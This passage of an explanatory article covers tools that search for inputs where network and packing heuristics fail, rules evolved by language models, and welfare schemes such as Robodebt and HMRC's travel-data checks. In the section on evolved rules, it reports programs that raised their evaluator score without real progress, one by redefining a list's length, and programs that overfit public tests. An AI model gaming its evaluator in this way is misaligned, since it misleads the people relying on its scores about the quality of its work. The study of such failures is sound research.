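| B4 | 12 | 13.16% | 17.89% |
| Abilene | 10 | 12.69% | 17.31% |
| SWAN | 8 | 2.29% | 22.08% |

The researchers calculated the percentages in the table by dividing each gap by the combined capacity of all the links. The 40% in the five-site example is a share of the traffic that the best routing carries, so it is not comparable with them. The five links in the example that carry 100 or 50 units have a combined capacity of 350, so its gap of 100 units is 28.6% by the table's measure.

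Every unit of traffic uses at least one link, so the best routing cannot carry more than the links' combined capacity. On the Cogentco input, demand pinning therefore carries at least 33.9% less than the best routing. The shortfall is larger if much of the traffic crosses several links.

Such inputs can be sparse and local, as real traffic usually is, meaning that few pairs of sites exchange data and most large demands are between sites close together. The researchers repeated the search on Cogentco, allowing large demands only between sites at most four links apart. For demand pinning, the share of site pairs with any demand fell from 54% to 12%, but the gap fell only from 33.9% to 33.4%. For POP, the gap fell from 20.76% to 20.70%. The search does not estimate how often these inputs would occur.

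### Repairing the heuristic

The bad inputs for demand pinning contained many demands that were just below the threshold and ran between distant sites. To test whether distance was the cause, the researchers built artificial ring-shaped networks and connected each site to some of its nearest neighbours. The gap was larger when sites had fewer of these connections and the shortest paths were longer.

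They then changed the rule to pin a small demand only if its shortest path has fewer than a set number of links. In the five-site example, a limit of two would stop the heuristic from pinning the demand from site 1 to site 3, and the network would carry all 250 units. With a limit of four links and a threshold of 1% of the average link capacity, the new rule reduced the largest gap found by a factor of 12.5.

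A stricter limit leaves more demands for the optimiser, so the routing takes longer to compute. But the new rule also makes a higher threshold safe. To keep the gap to about 5%, the original heuristic could pin only demands up to 0.1% of the average link capacity, while the new one could pin demands up to 5% of that capacity, as long as the sites were at most four links apart.

The researchers also tried running demand pinning and POP side by side and using the better result. The two heuristics fail on different inputs, so they expected a large improvement, but on Cogentco the gap shrank by only 6%. MetaOpt found inputs that were bad for both, with small demands between distant sites and large demands between nearby ones.

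### Where a guarantee and a search agree

A guarantee puts an upper bound on the worst gap between a heuristic's answer and the best one, and a bad input puts a lower bound on that gap. For first-fit decreasing, the two bounds can be equal. When the best packing uses six bins, the heuristic is guaranteed to use at most eight, and MetaOpt found a set of items for which it uses eight. Mathematicians had already constructed the same example by hand.

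Practical limits on the number of items and the granularity of their sizes can reduce the worst case. MetaOpt also found an eight-bin case with at most 20 items whose sizes were multiples of 1% of a bin. With at most 14 items, or with sizes in multiples of 5%, the most it found was seven bins.

The search also led to a new proof about packing items with two sizes, such as memory and processor time. A common version of first-fit decreasing sorts these items by the sum of their two sizes. Earlier work had shown that it could use almost twice as many bins as necessary, but only when the best packing used a very large number of bins. MetaOpt found inputs that made the heuristic use twice as many bins as necessary in every case the researchers tried. In one case, 12 items fit in four bins, but the heuristic used eight. Namyar and colleagues used the pattern in these inputs to prove that, for any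 number of bins from two up, there is a set of items that fits in that many bins but for which the heuristic uses twice as many.

### From one bad input to a whole region

MetaOpt returns one bad input at a time, and an engineer has to work out why the heuristic fails on it and which other inputs cause the same problem. XPlain, a prototype that Karimi and colleagues built on MetaOpt, automates part of this work.

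XPlain starts with an input from MetaOpt and tests random inputs around it, expanding the area in each direction until bad inputs become rare. It then fits a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests on the demands, to describe the boundary more precisely. A statistical test checks whether gaps inside the region are larger than those just outside. XPlain then excludes the region and runs MetaOpt again to find another bad input, repeating the process until it finds no more large gaps.

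In the five-site network, one such region contains inputs in which the demand from site 1 to site 3 is at or just below the threshold and the other demands are large enough to fill the main links. An operator who knows this could check whether new demands fall inside the region and use a slower method if they do.

XPlain also compares the decisions that the heuristic and the exact method make. For 3,000 inputs from one region, it marked the links that only one of them used. This showed that demand pinning sent the small demand through site 2, while the best routing used the detour. The comparison took 20 minutes, even for this small network.

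These explanations apply to one network at a time. So far, Karimi and colleagues have only proposed using XPlain to find general rules, for example that the gap grows with the length of the pinned paths.

### Heuristics that are hard to encode

To use MetaOpt, an engineer must describe the heuristic as a set of constraints or as a convex optimisation problem, one in which any solution that cannot be improved by small changes is the best overall. XPlain has its own language for describing heuristics, but it translates the description into a problem for MetaOpt, so its prototype has similar limits.

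Even a simple step can be hard to express. For example, a heuristic might route the largest 20% of demands before the rest. A programmer can find those demands with a few lines of code that sort the list. In MetaOpt, the solver has yet to choose the demands, so the engineer has to describe the sorting with constraints.

MetaOpt cannot analyse some other heuristics at all. These include Arrow, which solves a non-convex problem to reassign optical capacity after a fibre is cut, and heuristics that use neural networks.

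*Heuristic Analysis from Source Code via Symbolic-Guided Optimization* (Karimi, Kakarla and colleagues, 2026) works from the heuristic's program code instead of a mathematical description. Its tool, MetaEase, first finds inputs that send the program down different branches, such as one demand above the threshold and one below. From each starting point, it makes small changes that widen the gap between the heuristic's answer and the best one. To choose these changes, it runs the heuristic on 100 nearby inputs and fits a smooth curve to the results. An earlier version of the paper, *MetaEase*, includes tests on Arrow and on a neural network for routing. So far the tool accepts only numerical inputs, not categories such as types of request.

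LENS, a tool from October 2026, does not need the heuristic's code either. It only has to run the heuristic and compare the result with the best answer. Alizadeh, Namyar and colleagues (2026), in *Blackbox Performance Analysis of LLM-based Network Control*, trained it by trial and error to edit an input so that the gap between the two grows. For demand pinning on B4, it eventually found as large a gap as MetaOpt did, but took longer.

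The researchers also used LENS on a system that chooses routes with a language model. This system had scored more than 99.5% on test traffic similar to its training data, but LENS found demands that produced a gap of 57.5% of the combined link capacity. When the researchers capped individual demands and total demand at the highest levels in the training data, the gap was still about 15%.

### Why the worst gap may be larger

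An input with a gap of 30% proves that the worst gap is at least 30%, but the search may have missed a larger one. MetaOpt considers only a few values for each demand, examines large networks in pieces, and stops searching each piece after 20 minutes. Each of these shortcuts can exclude the worst input.

Tests of the heuristic that first routes the largest 20% of demands show how much a search can miss. The figures are again percentages of the combined link capacity.

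| Network | Largest gap found by MetaOpt | Largest gap found by MetaEase |
|---|---|---|
| Abilene | 0.02% | 30% |
| B4 | 25.47% | 25.47% |
| Uninett2010 | 0% | 12.86% |
| Cogentco | 0% | 4.36% |

MetaOpt had four times as much time as MetaEase, but an engineer who had used only MetaOpt might have concluded that the heuristic was almost perfect on Abilene. MetaEase can also miss large gaps. For demand pinning on Uninett2010, the largest gap it found was only 63% as large as the one MetaOpt found.

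MetaOpt can prove that a gap is the largest possible if it uses an exact rewriting and the solver finishes. Such proofs are practical mainly for small problems, and they cover only the network and input range that the engineer specified. The worst gap can change if a fibre fails or the operator adds a link.

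## Decision rules written by AI systems

People wrote first-fit and demand pinning. Engineers now also use language models to write such rules, by generating many versions and keeping the ones that score best on sample workloads. The generated rules often score much higher than the hand-written ones, but a rule with a high score can still crash, run slowly or give worse answers on some inputs.

### Propose, score and keep

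An engineer supplies a starting rule, a set of sample workloads and an evaluator, which is a program that runs a rule on the workloads and returns a score. The loop then works as follows:

1. The software sends the language model one or more of the best rules so far.
2. The model writes a changed or combined version.
3. The evaluator scores this version, usually by its mean result over the workloads.
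4. The software keeps the version if it scores well enough and goes back to step 1, until it has used up its time or money.

The result is an ordinary program that runs without a language model.

FunSearch, an early system of this kind, develops several groups of rules at once. As Karimi, Rouhana and colleagues explain in *Robust Heuristic Algorithm Design with LLMs* (2025), it regularly discards the half of the groups whose best rules score lowest and starts new groups from the best rules of the remaining groups.

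The loop of writing and scoring programs improves only what the evaluator measures. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experiments with Google's AlphaEvolve in which programs often scored higher without making progress on the real task. One user found that a program had created a new type of list and changed what its length meant.

A rule can also fit the sample workloads too closely. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) took programs that four such systems had evolved for contest problems and rescored them on the contest's private tests. Two of the systems overfitted on at least 30% of their problems. On one problem, a program's public score rose while its private rating fell by 1,610 points.

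Rules for bin packing have the same weakness. Sim, Renau and Hart (2025), in *Beyond the Hype*, tested five rules written by language models alongside others on 6,064 packing problems from 12 datasets. The best overall was best-fit, a hand-written rule that puts each item in the fullest bin with enough room. One of the FunSearch rules came last on every dataset. Another was the best of all on one dataset but eighth of ten overall, so a specialised rule can be useful if the operator knows what the inputs will look like. However, *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (2025) reports that simple rules with a few tuned parameters beat the evolved ones even on the kinds of data used to evolve them.

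### How a good mean hides failures

Suppose an evaluator compares two new rules with the old one on 100 workloads. Rule A lowers the cost by 10 on 95 of them and raises it by 2, 4, 6, 8 and 30 on the other five. Rule B lowers the cost by 4 on 95 workloads and by 1 on the other five. The mean saving is 9 for A and 3.85 for B, so a loop that selects by mean saving keeps A. If the five workloads that A makes worse all come from one customer, that customer gets worse service every time, and the mean doesn't show it.

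### Comparing the old and new programs

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AICHILLES*, built a tool that searches for such failures. AIChilles runs the original program and the evolved one on the same workload and checks whether the evolved program

- crashes or returns an invalid result where the original works,
- takes much longer,
- uses much more memory, or
- returns a worse answer.

Running both programs separates a flaw in the new rule from a workload that is hard for any rule.

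AIChilles first extracts the workload settings from the evaluator's code and uses a language model to work out which combinations are valid. It then assigns a separate AI agent to each type of failure, because a single agent that had found one crash tended to keep producing variations of it. It also records how often each line of the evolved program runs and favours workloads that produce a new pattern of counts.

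The researchers tested 30 evolved programs, covering five tasks, three evolution systems and two language models. They found 49 distinct weaknesses: 25 in running time, 11 in memory use, 7 in correctness and 6 in answer quality. Four other testing methods, including random inputs and a single AI agent, found none of the quality weaknesses in the same six hours.

The count does not measure how often these failures would occur in practice, since a single valid workload is enough to count as a weakness, and almost any change to a heuristic will make it worse on some input. The weaknesses in running time and memory are more worrying because many of them grow with the size of the workload.

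### A longer rule for placing models

One of the five tasks was to decide which language models should run on which graphics processors (GPUs) in a shared cluster. Each GPU needs spare memory for the intermediate results of the requests it is handling. The pressure on a GPU is the request load of its models divided by the memory left for these results. A good placement keeps the highest pressure on any GPU low.

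The original 45-line program takes the models in order of the pressure they create and puts each on the GPU with the lowest current pressure. With $M$ models and $G$ GPUs, it runs in about $MG$ steps because it checks every GPU once for each model.

An evolution system called Engram produced a 456-line replacement that tries several orderings and placement rules. After each attempt, the replacement repeatedly tests whether swapping or moving models between GPUs would help. Another system, OpenEvolve, produced a program of only 66 lines, but for each candidate GPU, the program scans all the others to calculate a penalty. This raises the number of steps from the order of $MG$ to the order of $MG^2$, or from about 5,000 to 250,000 for 100 models and 50 GPUs.

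Both replacements scored higher than the original on the benchmark. But a cluster needs a new placement whenever demand shifts, and it keeps running with the old one until the program finishes computing. If the program is slow, the delay can cancel the benefit, as it can with search guidance.

The new programs could also give worse placements. OpenEvolve's version orders models by their pressure multiplied by their size, so it may place small, busy models late. This helped on the benchmark, but it could produce a higher peak pressure than the original on workloads with many such models.

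In another task, the evolved program sometimes crashed. The program copies specialised parts of a language model, called experts, so that busy ones can share their load. The original adds one copy at a time and recalculates the load after each. The evolved version adds copies in batches of 20 from a list of the busiest experts. With only 8 experts and 288 places to fill, the list had 8 entries, and the program crashed when it tried to read a ninth. Even when it does not crash, it can copy the wrong experts, because the loads change within each batch.

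### What happened to the gains

Zhou and colleagues first added a warning about the four types of failure to the language model's instructions, but the resulting programs still had at least one weakness in every task. The researchers then ran AIChilles on each new candidate inside the loop. If it found a weakness, the candidate received a score of −100, and the language model received the workload that exposed it.

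The table shows the benchmark scores for the four tasks in which evolution had improved on the original program. Higher is better.

| Task | Original | Evolved for score alone | Evolved with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model placement | 21.89 | 26.25 (+19.9%) | 21.89 (0%) |
| Transaction scheduling | 2,725 | 4,081 (+49.8%) | 2,832 (+3.9%) |
| Ordering data for language models | 0.692 | 0.730 (+5.5%) | 0.712 (+2.9%) |
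| Balancing load between experts | 0.126 | 0.141 (+11.9%) | 0.153 (+21.4%) |

Most of the gain in the first two tasks disappeared, which suggests that the gain depended on the same changes that caused the weaknesses. The score rose in the last task, so removing weaknesses does not always reduce performance. But evolution involves chance, and the paper gives only one score for each setting.

AIChilles found no weaknesses in the final programs, but it had also filtered the programs during evolution. A different tool or a longer search might still find some.

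### Why a better average failed on short streams

AIChilles looks for individual failures. TAILOR, a system from November 2026, changes the score so that the loop favours rules with few serious failures. Karimi, Bostandoost and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Starts with the Objective*, tested it on GPU batch admission. In this task, requests to a language model arrive one by one, and a rule must accept or reject each without information about how many more will come. The aim is to fill a batch of limited capacity with the most valuable requests, and longer requests count as more valuable. The old rule is first come, first served.

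The researchers first had Claude Opus 5 write rules that maximised the mean improvement over the old rule. They used two days of request records from Microsoft's Azure cloud for training and five later days for testing. Over five runs, the new rules increased the accepted value by an average of 29.8%. But they did worse than first come, first served on 7.5% of request streams, most of them short.

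The new rules reject low-value requests to keep room for better ones. Suppose a batch has room for four requests, each worth 1 or 5. On a long stream, a first-come, first-served rule might accept three 1s and a 5, totaling 8, while a rule that waits for 5s could accept four of them, totaling 20. If the stream contains only four 1s, the first-come, first-served rule gets 4 and the waiting rule gets nothing. The large gains on long streams outweigh these losses in the average score, so the loop keeps the waiting rule.

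### Paired differences and the worst 5%

TAILOR runs the old rule $H$ and the new rule $H'$ on the same workload $I$ and calculates the paired difference

$$\Delta(I) = H'(I) - H(I).$$

Both terms are costs, so a negative difference is an improvement. When the aim is to maximise value, the cost is the negative of the value. In the example, the difference is −20 − (−8) = −12 on the long stream and 0 − (−4) = 4 on the short one. The new rule's cost alone is less informative, because a high cost may only mean that the workload is hard.

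The score is the conditional value at risk (CVaR) of these differences, here the mean of the worst 5%. For rule A in the earlier example, the worst five differences out of 100 are 2, 4, 6, 8 and 30, so the CVaR is 10. For rule B it is −1. A loop that minimises CVaR therefore keeps rule B.

A percentile would not have the same effect. With the differences sorted from best to worst, the 95th of the 100 values is −10 for rule A and −4 for rule B, so rule A still looks better, and it would look just as good if its worst loss were 3,000 instead of 30.

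A negative CVaR also guarantees a better mean. Every difference in the worst 5% is at least as high as every difference outside it, so the mean of the worst 5% cannot be lower than the mean of them all:

$$\mathrm{mean}(\Delta) \le \mathrm{CVaR}(\Delta).$$

If the right-hand side is below zero, the left-hand side must be too. The reverse is not true, since rule A has a mean of −9 and a CVaR of 10.

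There is a similar guarantee for the optimality gap, even though TAILOR never computes the best possible cost, $\mathrm{OPT}$. The new rule's gap on any workload is the old rule's gap plus the paired difference. Take the 5% of workloads on which the new rule's gap is largest. On these, the old rule's gap cannot average more than it does on its own worst 5%, and the paired difference cannot average more than its CVaR. Therefore

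$$\mathrm{CVaR}(H'-\mathrm{OPT}) \le \mathrm{CVaR}(H-\mathrm{OPT}) + \mathrm{CVaR}(\Delta).$$

If $\mathrm{CVaR}(\Delta)$ is negative, the new rule has a smaller average gap on its worst 5% of workloads than the old rule has on its own worst 5%. MetaOpt, by contrast, must include the optimal solution in its search, which is too slow for a loop that tests thousands of rules.

### Results for batch admission

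The table compares rules that Claude Opus 5 wrote for different scores, along with a rule that people designed in 2008. The percentages in the second and last columns are relative to the average value that first come, first served accepts. A positive number in the last column is a loss.

| What the loop optimised | Mean improvement | Streams with a worse result | Mean difference on the worst 5% |
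|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 29.8% | 7.5% | +9.2% |
| 95th percentile of the differences | 12.3% | 0.2% | −4.1% |
| 99th percentile of the differences | 8.7% | under 0.01% | −4.6% |
| CVaR of the differences | 12.3% | under 0.01% | −6.0% |
| Human-designed rule | 6.2% | 0% | −2.4% |

The rules optimised for CVaR limit how long they wait. They count the requests they have rejected and become less selective when too much of the batch is still empty. This almost eliminated the losses but also cut the average gain by more than half. An operator who cares only about total throughput might still prefer the first rule.

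The two other main tests had no such trade-off. Optimising CVaR instead of the mean gave a mean improvement that was 14% larger for packing virtual machines onto servers and 66% larger for choosing server locations. In the server-location test, it also changed the average result on the worst 5% from a loss of 0.65% to a gain of 0.57%.

### Training on hard inputs

Another approach is to keep the mean as the score but add difficult workloads to the samples. In *RAISE*, Liu, Figalli and colleagues (2026) pause the loop every five rounds to search for a workload on which the current best rule does badly, then add it to the samples and score all the rules again. The search can change how common each item size is, but only within a fixed distance of the original samples.

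In one set of bin-packing tests, with item sizes distributed differently from those in training, the best version of RAISE exceeded a theoretical minimum number of bins by 1.67%, best-fit by 1.95%, and EoH, a method that trains on fixed samples, by 4.78%. The paper also states that existing methods degrade by up to 19 times when the inputs change, but that figure compares EoH's 5.303% with RAISE's 0.273% on one type of input, not EoH's results before and after the change. Best-fit's result on that input was 0.300%.

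Robusta, which Karimi and colleagues presented in 2025, gives the language model more information about each failure. It uses MetaOpt to find inputs on which demand pinning performs badly and sorts them into regions. For each region, the model suggests improvements based on how the heuristic's choices differ from the optimal ones, and the loop then develops a separate rule. In a test on a 20-site network, Robusta's largest shortfall was 0.5% of the original heuristic's, compared with 14% for FunSearch.

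However, Robusta searched only for inputs that were bad for the original heuristic, so the new rules may have other weaknesses. On a network of 196 sites, a rule developed on a smaller network reduced the worst shortfall only from 46% to 27%. *MOSAIC* (Gungordu, Xiong and Fekri, 2026) addresses the narrow search by evolving the hard inputs together with the specialised rules, so that the inputs stay hard for the current rules.

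### Where the researchers disagree

Liu and colleagues object that Robusta doesn't limit which hard inputs it uses, so the loop may prepare for extreme cases that never occur in service. Their own tests give this argument mixed support. Removing the distance check from RAISE, which they say makes it similar to Robusta, raised average waste only from 1.95% to 2.01%. But leaving out the step that pulls distant workloads back to the edge of the permitted range raised it to 5.96%.

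The other dispute is about how to combine the results. RAISE ranks rules by their mean result because ranking by the worst result let one outlier decide which rules survived, which made the search unstable. TAILOR agrees that one outlier should not decide, but argues that finding hard inputs does not settle how much weight to give them. In TAILOR's batch-admission test, the rules from RAISE did worse than first come, first served on 7.4% of streams, about the same share as without hard inputs.

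That test put RAISE at a disadvantage because RAISE could change the value of requests but not the length of a stream, and short streams were the main problem. The researchers therefore also added hard streams of varying lengths. The resulting rules did worse than the old rule on 10.4% of streams, although their mean improvement rose to 39%. Adding the right kind of hard stream was not enough to prevent these worse results while the loop still optimised the mean.

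Independent evidence suggests that using a tail measure may matter more than which one is used. In *CVaR-RMD*, Cui and Niu (2026) compared several scores on packing, vehicle routing and factory scheduling. When the loop optimised the mean, the average loss on the worst 10% of cases was 10.03. It fell to 9.50 with CVaR, 9.62 with the single worst result and 9.66 when the loop tested hard cases more often. They measured losses relative to a hand-written heuristic in routing and scheduling, but relative to a theoretical minimum in packing, so their score is similar to TAILOR's in two of the three tasks.

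### What a certificate assumes

A rule may have a negative CVaR on the training workloads by luck. TAILOR therefore tests the finished rule on new workloads, about 28,000 for most tasks, and calculates an upper limit on its true CVaR:

$$U = \frac{(0.05-\varepsilon)\,C + \varepsilon M}{0.05}.$$

Here $M$ is an upper bound on how much worse the new rule can be than the old one on any workload, and $\varepsilon$ allows for sampling error. For 28,000 workloads and 99% confidence, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.009, and $C$ is the mean of the worst 4.1% of the measured differences. In effect, the formula treats the new rule as $M$ worse than the old one on 0.9% of workloads. When $C$ is −6, $U$ is negative only if $M$ is below about 27.

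If $U$ is negative, TAILOR certifies the rule. A rule whose true CVaR is zero or higher has at most a 1% chance of passing. The researchers must work out $M$ by analysing each program. This is easiest when the whole problem is known in advance, because the program can compute both the old and new solutions and return the better one, which makes $M$ zero. A program that has already rejected a request cannot do this.

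TAILOR certified 24 of 35 rules, which came from five runs on each of seven tasks. All five rules passed in batch admission and in two packing tasks, four passed in network routing, three in server placement and two in a matching task. None passed in a packing task where items arrive one at a time. A rule that fails may still be an improvement, since there may just have been too little evidence to certify it.

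For an eighth task, assigning jobs to machines, certification was impossible because the old rule was already optimal on at least 35% of the sampled workloads. No new rule can improve on those workloads, so the mean of the worst 5% of differences can never be negative.

A certificate applies only if future workloads come from the same distribution as the test workloads. Suppose a new rule raises the cost by 20 on short streams and lowers it by 10 on all others. If short streams make up 1% of the traffic, the CVaR over the worst 5% of traffic is (20 − 4 × 10) / 5 = −4, and the rule could pass. If their share rises to 5%, the CVaR becomes 20. An attacker could cause this shift by sending many short streams.

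The certificate also covers only the quality of the answers, not how long they take to compute. TAILOR rejected slow rules during training, but on new workloads most of its server-placement rules still exceeded the 5-millisecond limit.

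## Indirect evidence treated as fact in welfare decisions

Software can measure the length of a delivery route or count the bins a packing rule uses, but a welfare agency often has only a proxy for the fact that decides a claim. If the proxy is wrong, the harm depends largely on what the agency does before anyone checks it.

### From a mismatch to a debt

The process usually has four steps:

1. The agency compares its claimants with records that another body collected for a different purpose, such as tax returns or airline passenger lists.
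2. Software flags every claimant whose records disagree, or who lacks a record that the agency expected to find.
3. The agency treats the flag as a breach of the rules and stops the payment or raises a debt.
4. The claimant can reverse this by sending evidence before a deadline. Otherwise the decision stands.

The third step shifts the burden of proof to the claimant. An agency that wants money back would normally have to show that the claimant was not entitled to it, but here the claimant has to show that they were, often with payslips or tickets that are several years old. In the fourth step, the agency uses silence as another proxy, treating it as a sign that the claimant has no answer. But some people never receive the letter, and others think it is a scam.

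Good records do not prevent this problem if real breaches are rare. Suppose 100,000 claimants fly abroad, and 1,000 of them stay there while 99,000 come home. If the travel records miss 1% of the return journeys, the software flags 990 people who came home along with the 1,000 who did not, so about half of its flags are wrong.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme began in 2015 and used annual tax records to look for overpaid benefits. Australia pays benefits by the fortnight, and the amount depends on the recipient's earnings in that fortnight. The tax records showed only what each employer had paid over a longer period, usually a year. When they disagreed with the benefit records and the person did not supply payslips or bank statements, the system divided the total evenly between the fortnights and calculated a debt from the result.

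The following example uses invented figures. A woman receives a benefit for 13 fortnights while she has no earnings. She then finds work, leaves the benefit and earns 2,000 dollars in each of the year's remaining 13 fortnights. Her employer's record shows total earnings of 26,000 dollars and lists the job as lasting all year. The benefit rules let her earn 150 dollars per fortnight and reduce her payment by 50 cents for every dollar above that.

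| | Actual earnings per fortnight | Averaged earnings per fortnight | Correct reduction | Reduction after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 fortnights on benefit | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 425 |
| 13 fortnights in work | 2,000 | 1,000 | no benefit paid | no benefit paid |

Averaging assigns her 1,000 dollars in every fortnight, so the system calculates that each benefit payment was too high by (1,000 − 150) × 0.5 = 425 dollars. Over 13 fortnights, this adds up to a debt of 5,525 dollars, although she reported her income correctly and owes nothing.

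Averaging can also hide a debt. If a man on benefit all year earns 300 dollars every second fortnight and reports none of it, he owes 75 dollars for each of those 13 fortnights, or 975 dollars. His earnings average exactly 150 dollars a fortnight, so the system calculates no debt. Averaging is reliable only for people whose earnings hardly vary, and many people on benefits have casual work or move in and out of jobs.

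Government staff had used averaging before Robodebt, but they investigated about 20,000 cases a year. By late 2016, the automated system was starting about 20,000 a week. It raised about 1.76 billion Australian dollars in invalid debts against some 433,000 people, and the government collected about 751 million. In November 2019, the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaging alone was not valid. It later agreed to refund the money, and in 2021 the court approved a further 112 million dollars in compensation.

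In July 2023, a Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Officials had received legal advice in 2014 that averaging did not comply with the law, but the proposal that went to ministers in 2015 did not indicate that new legislation was needed. The Commission found that the scheme had saved about 406 million dollars and cost about 971 million. Evidence from the inquiry led to a new legal challenge, which the government agreed in September 2025 to settle for another 475 million dollars.

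### Michigan's MiDAS

The US state of Michigan made a similar mistake with unemployment benefits, and also accused people of fraud. From October 2013 to August 2015, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) compared claims with employers' wage records. In some cases it spread a quarter's wages evenly over the weeks, much as Robodebt spread a year's. When it found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer used. If no reply came within ten days, the system could record a finding of fraud without human involvement. The penalty was up to four times the disputed amount, plus interest.

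Michigan later reviewed its own decisions and reported in January 2017 that 93% of 22,427 automated findings of fraud were wrong. The completed review in August 2017 put the error rate at 85% for 40,195 fully automated findings and 44% for 22,589 findings in which staff had taken part. Staff involvement may not explain the whole difference, because the two groups may have contained different kinds of cases. In 2022 the state agreed to pay 20 million dollars to settle a lawsuit by people it had wrongly accused.

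### Travel records as evidence of emigration

The UK tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. Claimants generally have to live in the UK, but HMRC may have no contact with a family between a child's birth and sixteenth birthday. If the family moves abroad without reporting it, the payments can continue for years. *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, describes how HMRC tried to find such families.

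HMRC gave claimants' names, dates of birth and addresses to the Home Office, the UK interior ministry, which compared them with airline records. If a claimant appeared to have been out of the country for 12 weeks or more, the Home Office reported a match.

The rule depends on two unreliable inferences: that a person on an outbound passenger list left the country, and that a person with no recorded return stayed away. Airlines send passenger details before departure, so the records include people who never boarded. The UK does not collect border control data when people leave, and the data on arrivals was not available on the systems the Home Office used for sharing. The matching also covered only flights at first, so a family that flew to France and came home by ferry had no recorded return.

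*'Deeply troubling'*, an article by The Detail, a news site that investigated the scheme, describes several such cases. One woman lost her payments over a planned trip to a wedding in Norway, although the wedding was cancelled and she never went. Another was in intensive care with sepsis on the day of her flight. A single parent in east Yorkshire received a letter saying that she had moved to Spain, although she had no passport and had never been there. She ignored the letter because she thought it was a scam, and then her payment did not arrive.

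HMRC knew the data had gaps. The Home Office had advised that travel records could not establish where someone lived and were only a starting point for further enquiries.

### The pilot

HMRC tested the method between March and December 2024 on a random sample of 200,000 claimants. The Home Office returned 4,262 matches. HMRC removed 79 of these for reasons such as the claimant's death or a government posting abroad. Experienced staff then looked for evidence of continuing UK employment in records from Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system employers use to deduct income tax. This check cleared another 527 people.

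HMRC opened enquiries into the remaining 3,656 claimants and immediately stopped their payments. It found 2,245 of them ineligible, but the other 1,411 (39%) were entitled to the money. If the people cleared by the employment check are included, the travel data was wrong in 46% of the cases investigated.

HMRC considered this a success. It found 61% of the claimants in these enquiries ineligible, compared with 50% in its other Child Benefit checks, and took the high rate as support for suspending payments immediately. The National Audit Office also describes the pilot's results as strong. The travel data worked well for choosing whom to contact, since it picked out about 2% of the sample and more than half of those people were ineligible. But with 61% ineligible, stopping payments before checking eligibility would cut off about two eligible families for every three ineligible ones.

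### The rollout of August 2025

HMRC made three changes between the pilot and the national rollout, one of them by accident.

HMRC's most damaging change was to move the employment check from the start of the process to the end. It had planned to use staff with experience of tax credit investigations, but they were not available in time, and HMRC considered the check too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them. Operational and policy staff decided to move the check at a workshop in May 2025, without a formal assessment of the risks.

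HMRC also wrote a new form for people who had travelled to most European countries. It had 14 pages and 73 questions, compared with 14 questions in the pilot. HMRC had not tested the form, and believes most claimants in the rollout received it.

The accidental change extended the matching to absences over the previous five years instead of 12 months. HMRC noticed this only after the rollout had begun, because the proportion of claimants matched had stayed about the same. Some families had to account for a holiday from years earlier, and some of the children concerned had not been born at the time of the supposed absence.

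New enquiries rose from 219 in the first week to 5,240 in the week of 20 October. By the time HMRC stopped opening enquiries at the end of October, it had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants. It had received 40,537 matches in all and postponed the cases it had not yet started.

Many people in Northern Ireland fly out of Belfast and return through Dublin, then cross a land border where nobody records their arrival. Of the 826 claimants there whose payments HMRC stopped, 744 (90%) turned out to be eligible. The pilot had revealed little of this problem. Dunton (2026), in *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error*, reports a senior official's estimate that the pilot had probably included only about 140 cases from Northern Ireland.

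HMRC told the auditors that it had not used automated decision-making, because staff opened each enquiry and suspended each payment by hand. But every enquiry began with a suspension, and staff no longer checked employment records first. In most cases, the travel match therefore determined whether a family lost its payments, even though a person suspended them.

After problems emerged in mid-October, HMRC brought back a simplified employment check. By mid-November, this had restored 5,327 payments, all to people whose UK employment already appeared in HMRC's own records. HMRC also apologised, gave claimants four more weeks to reply, and let them confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 claimants, or about £63 each.

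The missing check explains only part of the harm. The 5,327 people it cleared were 38% of the eligible claimants the auditors counted. This figure is rough because some people in work had probably proved their eligibility by telephone before the check reached them, and because the simplified check was more lenient than the original. Still, thousands of eligible families would have lost their payments even with the check in place, as 1,411 did in the pilot.

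### Why sources report 59%, 63% and 71%

Published figures for the share of the 23,794 claimants who were eligible range from 59% to 71%. The figures refer to different dates, and HMRC later found that the two higher ones were wrong.

The 63% figure comes from *Child Benefit* (Tomlinson, 2025), a Treasury minister's written answer to Parliament, which stated that HMRC had confirmed 14,994 claimants as eligible by 30 November 2025. The 71% is the share whose payments HMRC had restored by the end of December, as its head, John-Paul Marks, told a parliamentary committee in January.

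In March 2026, Marks told the committee that both counts had been too high. According to Beyond the Vote's summary of Marks's letter, *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026), HMRC had included people it had screened without ever opening an enquiry. Marks (2026) published a corrected monthly series in a letter of 2 September.

The 59% is the National Audit Office's figure for April 2026. It combines 8,829 people HMRC had confirmed as eligible with the 5,327 cleared by the employment check.

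| Date of count | Eligible | Ineligible | Still open | Eligible share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2025, first reported | 14,994 | 1,019 | 7,781 | 63% |
| 30 November 2025, corrected | 10,800 | 1,000 | 12,000 | 45% |
| 31 December 2025, first reported | 17,048 | 1,109 | about 5,600 | 71% |
| 31 December 2025, corrected | 12,800 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 54% |
| April 2026, National Audit Office | 14,156 | 9,010 | 628 | 59% |
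| 27 July 2026, HMRC | 14,400 | 9,300 | 100 | 61% |

The best current figure is therefore about 61%. The National Audit Office's press release gives a lower number, stating that over 8,000 eligible claimants lost their payments. This seems to leave out the people cleared by the employment check, who had also lost their payments.

The early counts were also misleading because HMRC closed the eligible cases first. Eligible claimants had a strong incentive to reply quickly, while people who had moved abroad often did not reply at all. At the end of December, 8% of closed cases had ended in a finding of ineligibility, but two months later 41% had. News reports in the winter that only 4.3% of the families had been claiming wrongly were accurate about the findings so far but gave little information about the thousands of open cases.

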